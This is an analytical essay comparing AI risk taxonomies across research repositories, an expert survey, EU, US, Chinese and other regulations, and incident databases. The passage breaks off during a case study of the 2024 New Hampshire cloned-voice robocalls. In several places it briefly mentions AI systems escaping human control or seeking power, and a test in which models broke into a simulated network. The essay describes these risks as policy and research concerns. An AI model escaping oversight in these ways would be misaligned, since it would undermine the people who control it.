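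To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. A model that underestimates everyone's income by 10% is biased, even though it makes the same percentage error for every group. In social science and law, "bias" usually refers to differences between groups. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for speakers with one accent and 15% for speakers with another. Shelby and colleagues would call that a quality-of-service harm. If an employer then rejects applicants because of garbled transcripts, the rejections are also an allocative harm. A lawyer would ask whether the accent is associated with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, and whether the employer can justify the practice.

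Even with separate terms for these meanings, people who agree on the error rates might still disagree about whether a 10-point gap is a harm if nobody uses the transcripts for anything important.

### Combining two classifications

Suppose one person sorts a set of risks by cause and another sorts the same set by harm, and each puts every risk in exactly one category. They can combine their classifications by grouping together only the risks that share both a cause category and a harm category. Mathematicians call the result the common refinement.

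The common refinement of two classifications sorts items by both at once, with one category for each overlap between them. If the classifications have *m* and *n* categories, none of them empty, the refinement has at most *m* × *n* categories and at least as many as the larger classification. It has the fewest when one classification subdivides the other. Sorting towns by both country and province, for example, produces no more categories than sorting them by province alone. The refinement has the most categories when every category of one classification overlaps with every category of the other, as can happen when one sorts risks by cause and the other by harm.

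The MIT repository shows how quickly the number can grow. Its taxonomy of causes asks three questions, each with three possible answers:

- Who or what caused the risk: a human, an AI system, or other?
- Was it intentional, unintentional, or other?
- Did it arise before deployment, after deployment, or other?

The repository classifies risks using three questions, each with three possible answers, including "Other", which covers cases where the original source was unclear. This gives 27 combinations of answers. Crossing them with the 24 subdomains of the repository's taxonomy of harms and hazards gives 648 cells. Slattery and colleagues list 1,725 risks in the 2026 edition, an average of about 2.7 per cell.

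The actual distribution is less even than that. In the 2025 edition, which had 1,612 risks, "lack of capability or robustness" accounted for 9%, or about 145, an average of roughly five for each of its 27 cells. "AI welfare and rights" accounted for less than 1%, or at most 16 risks, so at least 11 of its 27 cells were empty.

Removing "other" would reduce the total to 2 × 2 × 2 × 24 = 192 cells. In the same edition, however, 20% of risks were classed as "other" for who or what caused them, 31% for intent and 25% for timing. At least 31% of the risks would therefore disappear, leaving an average of at most about six per cell. Adding a facet with four levels of severity would instead increase the original 648 cells to 2,592, and at least 867 of them would be empty even if no two of the 1,725 risks shared a cell.

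A common refinement of two taxonomies can help someone find a particular risk, but it is a poor basis for statistics because moving one or two entries could double the count in a cell. It also requires someone to classify every risk under both taxonomies. If one agency publishes only totals by cause and another only totals by harm, nobody can work out how many risks fall under each combination of cause and harm.

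### Facets instead of a single tree

The main attraction of faceted classification is that it needs few definitions. The MIT team needed only 33 (3 + 3 + 3 + 24) to cover 648 categories, because users choose an answer to each question and combine them.

A single tree has to sort risks by one attribute first. Sorting by the 24 subdomains would make someone who wanted every intentional risk search 24 branches, while sorting by intent would split discrimination between the intentional, unintentional and other branches. Facets let readers filter the list by either attribute. AVID takes this approach when it describes its views for auditors and developers as sections of a single space with three dimensions: domain, category within that domain, and stage of development.

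AVID now also lets organisations apply their own taxonomies to its records. Majumdar argues that security teams think in severity scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and engineers in stages of development, so the records should support all three.

Facets also make risks more work to classify and create more opportunities for error. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* checked its method by having a language model sort the risks in the MIT repository into the repository's seven domains. The model agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. If it agreed equally often on each of the three questions about cause, and disagreements were independent, all four answers would match for only 0.83⁴ ≈ 47% of risks.

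Many of those disagreements were not clear mistakes. One entry stated that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coders filed it under discrimination and toxicity, while the language model chose misinformation. Saeri and colleagues chose the MIT taxonomy partly because they understood its categories to be mutually exclusive, but they acknowledge that some of its risks overlap and that their survey forced experts to treat them as distinct. Adding facets for cause does not resolve overlap between categories within a single facet.

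A newcomer can browse a tree-structured taxonomy through its contents page, whereas a faceted database is useful mainly to people who already know which questions to ask. Two faceted databases can also be compared only on the facets they share.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some disagreements between fields would remain whichever facets a taxonomy used. The best known is between researchers who focus on harms that AI already causes and those who focus on possible catastrophes. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored real harms from systems already in use. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics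 and nuclear war.

Each group's taxonomies leave out much of what worries the other. Shelby and colleagues have no separate category for human extinction or for AI that escapes human control. Either could go under social system harms, alongside growing inequality, but that would barely show how different they are. Hendrycks and colleagues cover only catastrophic risks, so they have no category for a hiring algorithm that unfairly rejects ten thousand people.

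These omissions alone do not prove a substantive dispute, but one arises when people have to decide which risks deserve laws, money and attention.

Those who put present harms first can point to identifiable victims and to companies that could change their practices. They also object that talk of all-powerful future systems advertises AI companies' products and distracts regulators from current abuses. A common reply is that society cannot learn about an irreversible catastrophe by waiting for the first one, and that governments prepare for pandemics before they start.

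But the same could be said of any imaginable catastrophe. Deciding which ones to prepare for requires some estimate of their probability, and there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Researchers can at least test whether systems have the abilities a given catastrophe would require, which provides indirect evidence but is much better than relying on imagination alone.

Concerns about current harms and future risks from AI overlap more than public debate suggests. A company that gains great power through AI could abuse its workers now and become impossible to control later. Measures such as liability for developers could reduce both risks. Even so, a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many should check hiring software and how many should check frontier laboratories.

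The remaining disagreement is partly about facts, namely how probable the catastrophes are, and partly about values. Two people could agree that one policy would prevent an injustice that is sure to happen to ten thousand people, and that another would prevent a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and still choose different policies. They might give different weight to people not yet born, or to the injustice falling on people who are already badly off. A shared taxonomy could list both risks, but it would not resolve their disagreement about which matters more.

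### What the expert survey found

The survey by Saeri and colleagues offers some evidence on how experts set priorities. Between September and November 2025, experts from 37 countries answered the same questions in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For each risk in their areas of expertise, they estimated the probability of five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the five probabilities adding up to 100%.

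If organisations and governments took no additional measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The five with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
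| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are almost equal, so the order of these five means little. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, and someone who cares mostly about catastrophes would rank dangerous capabilities well above false information.

The survey also defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, or harms such as "authoritarian lock-in". A wave of AI-assisted fraud could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the probability of mass death. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They also note that specialists in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled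 forecasters do.

The published results do not compare experts by discipline, so they cannot show whether lawyers and computer scientists, for example, have different priorities. The severity ratings are also hard to compare across risks, because a different group of experts rated each risk. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the transparency of AI systems.

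One question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% chose, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own expertise more striking, or that the severity scale may miss something that matters to them.

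The experts disagreed about severity mainly because they differed on how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime. Some experts doubted that current systems could have their own goals. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle disputes about who is exposed to a risk, but that disputes about who is responsible for dealing with it are largely about values.

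## How the EU, the United States, China and other regions define the risks

Governments differ in which AI risks they require companies to control. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read each document line by line, extracted every risk it explicitly mentioned, and grouped similar risks into broader categories. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented risks that were not in the text. Several of the policies have since changed, so the results are now mainly useful as a baseline.

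### What the three governments covered in 2024

The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. For example, Google's rules for its Gemma models forbid unlicensed accounting, which falls under "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category is part of "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational risks".

The taxonomy covers fewer separate concerns than its 314 categories, because it pairs every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data (72 categories) and every kind of discrimination with each of 20 protected characteristics (60 categories). Together these make up 42% of the total. If another company banned discrimination based on accent, for example, the taxonomy would gain three categories.

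At the third level, which has 45 categories, the governments covered about half:

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Third-level categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), AI Act | 23 |
| United States | President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 | 20 or 16 |
| China | Five regulations and standards | 23 |

The paper gives two figures for the United States, 20 in a caption and 16 in the text, without explaining the difference. It also reports that only seven categories came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. The EU figure of 23 includes risks from the Act's recitals, which explain its aims but are not binding, and from the GDPR, which is binding. The contrast between 7 and 23 therefore somewhat understates how much of EU law is binding.

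Another figure needs correcting. According to the paper, the three jurisdictions share seven categories, but it names ten:

- automated decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan
- AI systems that operate unsafely without human control
- professional advice, such as medical or legal advice
- unfair conduct in markets
- misrepresentation
- violations of particular rights, such as intellectual property
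- invasions of privacy
- the kinds of sensitive data that such invasions involve
- discrimination
- other crimes and unlawful acts

These ten appear to belong to seven second-level categories, so the paper's count may be at the wrong level. Even if ten is right, 13 of the EU's 23 categories were missing from the American order, the Chinese rules or both, yet the paper describes the overlap as a sign of "global consensus".

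All these counts depend on how the researchers matched legal texts to categories. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, and AIR 2024 files this ban under "hate/toxicity". A system that detects signs of dementia in people and sells them useless insurance would break the ban, but few people would call it hateful. Filing the ban under manipulation instead would change which risks the EU appears to share with other governments.

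### What broad agreement hides

AIR 2024 warns that policies can agree on broad categories but share little at the most detailed level. Every company's policy prohibits harassment, for example. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 kinds, such as threats, shaming and publishing someone's private details, and no company's policy mentions more than six of them. Most of the companies also forbid celebrating suffering, but Mistral, a French company, specifies denial of atrocities such as the Holocaust, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu specify whitewashing wars of aggression.

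Discrimination, one of the ten shared categories, shows the same problem among governments. China's current standard for generative AI lists discrimination by regional origin and by occupation, but not by sexual orientation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists sexual orientation, but neither regional origin nor occupation. Both lists are open-ended, so a court or regulator could add other grounds. But a company that tested its model only against the listed grounds would run different tests for China and the EU, and would report both sets of results under "discrimination".

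Sometimes the governments also agree on more specific risks. AIR 2024 found that all three governments mention biased algorithms, lack of human oversight and wrong decisions as risks of automated decision-making.

The level of detail also affects what tests can find. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the 314 categories into 5,694 risky requests and tested 22 language models on them. The models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category. All of them refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. These models are now old, but newer ones could have similar gaps, which a single score for hate speech would hide.

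### The European Union: uses and powerful models

The AI Act's main classification sorts AI systems by use into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face and scanning a crowd for suspects can use the same technology, but the Act imposes very different duties on each use. EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 without changing how the Act defines the risks.

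Classifying AI systems by use works poorly for general-purpose models, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants. The EU AI Act therefore has a second classification for models, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Its part on the most powerful models, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Chapter*, starts from broad aims: to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The list of risks that every developer of such a model must assess is much narrower. The evaluation organisation METR includes the same four in a sample safety framework for companies:

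- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify.

Both classifications can apply to one product. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the tool is high-risk because of its use, and the model's developer has to assess the four systemic risks. Unfair rejections are a major concern under the first classification but are not among the four systemic risks. Whether the EU treats discrimination as a major AI risk therefore depends on which classification is meant.

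### The United States: a changing federal list and new state laws

In July 2024 NIST published a profile of generative AI, known as NIST AI 600-1, to accompany its voluntary risk management framework. It lists 12 risks:

1. CBRN information or capabilities
2. confabulation (false statements presented with confidence)
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
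6. harmful bias and homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration, such as relying on a system too much
8. information integrity, which includes misinformation
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration, such as faulty parts from suppliers

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. It was the only American document in AIR 2024, and the only document in the taxonomy to mention "disempowering workers", which covered practices such as excessive surveillance of employees. A new version based on current policies would need another source for this category or would have to omit it.

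In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. NIST lists its 12 risks in a separate document, but applying the same policy there would affect at least three of them: information integrity, environmental impacts, and harmful bias. The plan kept other risks and called for the government to evaluate frontier models for dangers involving weapons and cyberattacks.

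Part of this dispute is over what counts as a harm. An executive order issued with the plan required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. Suppose a developer stops an image generator from drawing every surgeon as a white man. Someone who follows NIST's 2024 profile could record this as reducing harmful bias, while an official who follows the order might record the same change as introducing bias.

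States have meanwhile passed laws with their own definitions. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with CBRN weapons, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. This definition largely overlaps with three of the EU's four systemic risks, but does not include the fourth, manipulation, as a separate category. The overlap is large enough that a later version of the sample framework, by METR (2025), combines both sets of rules in one document and marks which parts come from the EU code and which from California's law.

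Texas's AI law is much further from the European approach to discrimination. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. EU law can treat unequal results as discrimination even if nobody intended them. If a hiring system rejects far more women than men because of a careless choice of training data, the harm is likely to count as discrimination under EU law but not under Texas's AI law.

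A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so the definitions in those laws may not last. Either way, a comparison that treats the United States as one jurisdiction with one list of risks is now out of date.

### China: content rules and a broader framework

China also has two main classifications, one for the content that AI systems produce and one for AI risks in general.

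The first is in a national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks), such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and promotion of violence or pornography
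- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations (5), such as revealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights (7), such as damage to their health, reputation or privacy
- failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information (2), through inaccurate or unhelpful answers

The standard also in effect prioritises some risks by requiring more test questions for them. Companies need at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, such as incitement to subvert state power, and at least 20 for each of the others, such as endangering someone's physical or mental health. In tests, at least 90% of a model's outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

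Companies must also test whether a model refuses questions it should answer. They need a set of at least 500 such questions, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The standard therefore permits some discussion of politics, but leaves companies to work out the limits of acceptable answers.

The second classification comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), divides risks into inherent risks and application risks. Inherent risks come from the technology, such as biased training data or algorithms that nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with making weapons.

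Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, these include job losses, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education. It also describes a new grading system with five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The EU's tiers rely mostly on the first factor, so a change in the number of users could change a system's grade in China but would not normally change its tier in the EU.

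The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It keeps the three classes and the grading, and adds an appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Its preface also raises the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves faster than people can predict or control. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the new version covers agents and robots separately because their online actions can now have effects in the physical world. Wen added that the framework is guidance, not law, but regulators can use it to judge companies.

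### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen problems and "security" for deliberate attacks, so a translator of a Chinese document has to choose one each time the word appears.

Translators can choose differently between "safety" and "security" for the same text. The 2025 Chinese standard carries the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Georgetown University's CSET, which published a full translation, used "safety" in the title and in most other places because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. CSET used "security" in passages about keeping intruders out of a company's computers.

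As a result, someone who searches English translations for China's rules on "AI safety" may miss some of them, and someone who counts how often each term appears is partly measuring translators' habits. The German *Sicherheit* also has both meanings. Even TC260's own contents page for Framework 3.0 translates the same Chinese term for the third class of risks as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next. A glossary could fix all of these problems without requiring anyone to change their views on AI.

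### What "systemic risk" means

"Systemic risk" is harder to fix, because several of its meanings are established in law or official reports. In finance, where the term is best known, it means the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread and damage the whole economy. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it for harms that very large online platforms and search engines might cause or spread, and the AI Act uses it for dangers from the most capable models.

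The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 30 countries supported, uses "systemic risk" for broad social effects that do not depend on what any single model can do. India's *AI Governance Guidelines*, published by its IT ministry in November 2025, use the same term for disruptions to the supply of AI.

| Text | Where the risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation | Connections between institutions | One bank's collapse brings down others |
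| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Recommendations spread illegal content |
| AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Widespread use of AI across society | Many people lose their jobs |
| India's guidelines | The supply chain for AI | A trade dispute cuts off access to chips |

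The AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report* are the easiest to confuse, because both deal with advanced general-purpose AI and Bengio helped lead the work on both the EU's code and the report. Yet none of the four risks that the code requires every developer to assess is systemic in the report's sense. The report classes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Its own systemic risks, such as job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, are not among the code's four and most closely match the Chinese class of derivative risks.

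A crosswalk that matched categories by name would therefore link the wrong ones. Readers can learn from the report's glossary that the AI Act defines the term differently, but a program that compares only labels would miss this.

### Whether the regions are converging

China, the EU and the United States now all treat some catastrophic risks as matters for government. The EU's code covers CBRN weapons and loss of control. TC260's first framework already included AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that Framework 2.0 covered both in more depth. Framework 2.0 describes how terrorists might obtain knowledge about weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents, and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations in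 which people lose control of a system. An expert quoted by China Daily presented it as moving closer to international norms. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

But the shared vocabulary makes the agreement look closer than it is. "Loss of control" has at least three meanings in English versions of the Chinese frameworks:

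- a system such as a self-driving car malfunctions because of misuse or an attack
- an advanced AI escapes human control and seeks power
- knowledge about how to make weapons spreads beyond the people who should have it

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The glossary separates two aspects: a system stops behaving according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. Only the second closely resembles what the EU's code means by the term. A chatbot that insults customers until someone switches it off would fit the first aspect but not the second.

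The texts also differ in legal force. The AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and following the code is one way to meet them. TC260's frameworks are voluntary. Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules have so far mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect this to change. But they think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, so the difference in legal force could shrink.

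Naming a risk does not show how seriously a government takes it either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This may be changing. A later issue, from September 2026, reports that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

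Some differences would remain even if every government adopted the same glossary, because governments disagree about what counts as harm. The clearest example is "disrupting social order", a category that AIR 2024 found only in Chinese regulations and in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu. It includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. If someone asks a chatbot to write a speech arguing that the ruling party should give up power, a Chinese company might have to treat the speech as incitement, while in the United States and the EU it is ordinary political speech.

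All three governments worry about foreign interference in their politics, and several EU countries also restrict speech, for example by making Holocaust denial a crime. But European bans of this kind mostly protect groups of people, while the Chinese category protects the state and its political system.

A unified taxonomy does not remove this conflict and can obscure it. AIR 2024 says that Chinese regulators' efforts to enforce such categories are censorship, but its taxonomy lists the categories alongside fraud and child abuse. In every category, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues gives a model the best score for refusing a request, so a model that declined to criticise a government could look safer than one that agreed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, because jurisdictions have different requirements. A separate score for each jurisdiction would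 be better than one overall average, because readers could then ignore the categories they reject.

China and the United States also disagree substantively about whether restricting exports of AI chips creates risk or reduces it. The first TC260 framework lists export restrictions by "certain countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China as a safeguard, partly to slow the development of military AI.

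The evidence suggests that regions are converging on the names of a few catastrophic risks, but much less on how important those risks are and what companies must do about them. They show little sign of converging on political speech, and the United States has moved away from Europe on discrimination.

### India, South Korea, Africa and Latin America

About three quarters of the world's people live outside the EU, the United States and China. Governments elsewhere have borrowed from all three and added risks of their own.

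India's guidelines name six groups of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Most of these resemble EU categories, but the definitions differ. The guidelines use "systemic" for supply chain risks and connect loss of control with disruption of public order. They also propose that India develop its own way of assessing risk, based on evidence of harm in the country, and draw attention to deepfakes that target women.

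South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It places duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used for drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical care, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. Unlike the EU's law, it has no tier of banned uses. It also has separate safety duties for very large models, but its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

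The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) includes concerns that appear in few Western taxonomies, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge and damage to African values and heritage, alongside more familiar ones such as bias and job losses. Because it is a strategy rather than a law, it reflects the member states' shared concerns more than companies' legal obligations.

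Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 with tiers for excessive and high risk, much like the EU's. Before the vote, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list, although the algorithms themselves had not changed. The boundary of the category was partly the result of a political bargain, so legal categories are imperfect evidence of where the dangers lie.

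### Rewriting harm categories for local contexts

Some researchers think general taxonomies are the wrong starting point for local decisions. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) argues that what counts as a harm depends on the norms of the place where people use a system. It borrows the idea of "vernacularisation" from Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist who studied how communities adapt human rights to their own circumstances. In vernacularisation, members of the community take the categories they find useful and rework them, whereas in translation specialists look for the nearest local equivalent of each category.

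The main example is education, where privacy works differently than elsewhere. Pupils and parents accept that teachers monitor children closely and share sensitive information with parents and other staff. But pupils also need somewhere they can make mistakes without embarrassment. Suppose an AI tutor records every wrong answer a girl gives. Sending the record to her teacher might be acceptable, while showing it to her classmates could make her afraid to try again. A general category such as "disclosure of personal information" covers both and doesn't help a school tell them apart.

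The argument is persuasive for schools, but Kennedy and Vargas Campos do not test it on a country or region. National differences may be harder to handle, because a country contains many communities that disagree with each other, and someone has to decide who speaks for them. A government could defend "disrupting social order" as a local category that outsiders fail to understand. Kennedy and Vargas Campos could reply that a category imposed by officials does not qualify, because they want communities themselves to do the rewriting. In practice, it may be difficult to tell whether people had a real say.

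Kennedy and Vargas Campos observe that the sectors most in need of local categories, such as education, often lack the money and trained staff to produce them. If a thousand school districts each wrote their own taxonomy, their figures would also be hard to add up.

One compromise is to share the broad categories and let each place define its own subdivisions, as the UN's guidelines allow for official statistics. This works when the local concern is a special case of a shared category. It would probably work for the girl's wrong answers, which a school could place in a subdivision of privacy. It works less well for the African Union's concern about indigenous knowledge, because the obvious category is intellectual property, and intellectual property law usually protects a known creator for a limited time. A herbal remedy that a community has used for centuries has no known creator, and any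 protection would have expired long ago.

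## How incident databases classify the same events

Researchers who want to know which AI harms actually happen rely mostly on a few public databases. Four of them cover all countries and industries:

| Database | Who or what finds the events | What it admits | Who assigns the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Its editors and members of the public | Alleged harms and near harms that implicate an AI system | Outside contributors, some using language models |
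| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC and members of the public | Incidents and "issues" involving AI, algorithms or automation | AIAAIC |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards | An AI model |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database supplies them | Whatever the AI Incident Database admits | A language model |

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". AIAAIC describes its repository as an independent initiative in the public interest.

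### Why the counts differ

In September 2024, the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents, while AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. About six weeks later, the OECD's monitor listed some 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many. The MIT tracker adds no events of its own.

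The gap between the two databases is growing. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 records by early December, after adding roughly 32 a day since mid-September. Editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, fewer than two a day.

Part of the difference comes from hazards. On 1 December 2026 the monitor's new records included a warning from Denmark's central bank about cyberattacks, a plan to put a data centre in orbit, and a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, but none of these nearly harmed anyone.

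The databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The monitor groups news articles that seem to cover the same event, and it can split one event into separate incidents or merge two events into one. It recorded a cyberattack on Canadian government networks twice on the same day, once alone and once combined with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network.

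Editors of the AI Incident Database instead collect all the reports about an event under one number. They also add "variants", similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system. One number can therefore stand for very different amounts of harm. Incident 1482 is a $13,000 extortion scam that used a cloned voice of one man's daughter, while Incident 1585 covers Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled how to count a failure that recurs, or a harm that one model spreads across many people.

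Even changes within one database can mislead. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 new incidents he grouped under political influence came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile, because the international press had largely ignored these cases.

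### The CSET, GMF and AIAAIC taxonomies

The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown's CSET separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage, as when a delivery robot smashes a bus shelter. Intangible harm covers the rest, such as a rights violation that causes no observable physical or financial harm. The framework then sorts harms into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights.

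The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. Coders record what the system was for, which technology it used, and how it failed technically. If police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, a coder could enter face recognition as the "known" goal but might enter distributional bias (training data that poorly represents the people the system meets) only as a "potential" failure.

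AIAAIC's taxonomy covers only harms. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, define nine types, which they divide into 69 subtypes:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

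The subtypes can overlap, and annotators may choose as many as they like. If a chatbot's bad diet advice makes someone ill, that is "personal health deterioration", a physical harm. If it makes thousands of people ill, it is probably also "damage to public health", a societal harm. Annotators mark each harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely.

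In GMF, "potential" therefore means that the coder is unsure of the technical label, even if the harm is certain, whereas in AIAAIC's taxonomy it means that the harm itself may not have happened. Merging the two columns would mix up uncertain causes with uncertain harms.

### The cloned-voice calls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, many residents received a recorded call that sounded like President Biden. It encouraged them not to vote, according to *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office. Steve Kramer, a consultant who worked for a rival candidate, had hired a magician named Paul Carpenter to make the recording with AI. The caller ID falsely named Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, as the caller. The Federal Communications Commission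 (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 628* records the calls as one incident with 15 reports. It lists the harmed parties as New Hampshire voters, Sullivan, Biden and "Democratic integrity". It lists the AI system's developer and deployer as "Unknown", although the description on the same page names Kramer, Carpenter and the company that distributed the calls. Contributors have applied GMF and the MIT taxonomies to the incident, but not CSET's.

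A language model assigned the MIT labels on that page. It classified the calls under "Malicious Actors & Misuse", in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and labelled the cause as human, intentional and post-deployment.

The OECD's monitor has at least six records of the same calls, because it created new ones as the story developed:

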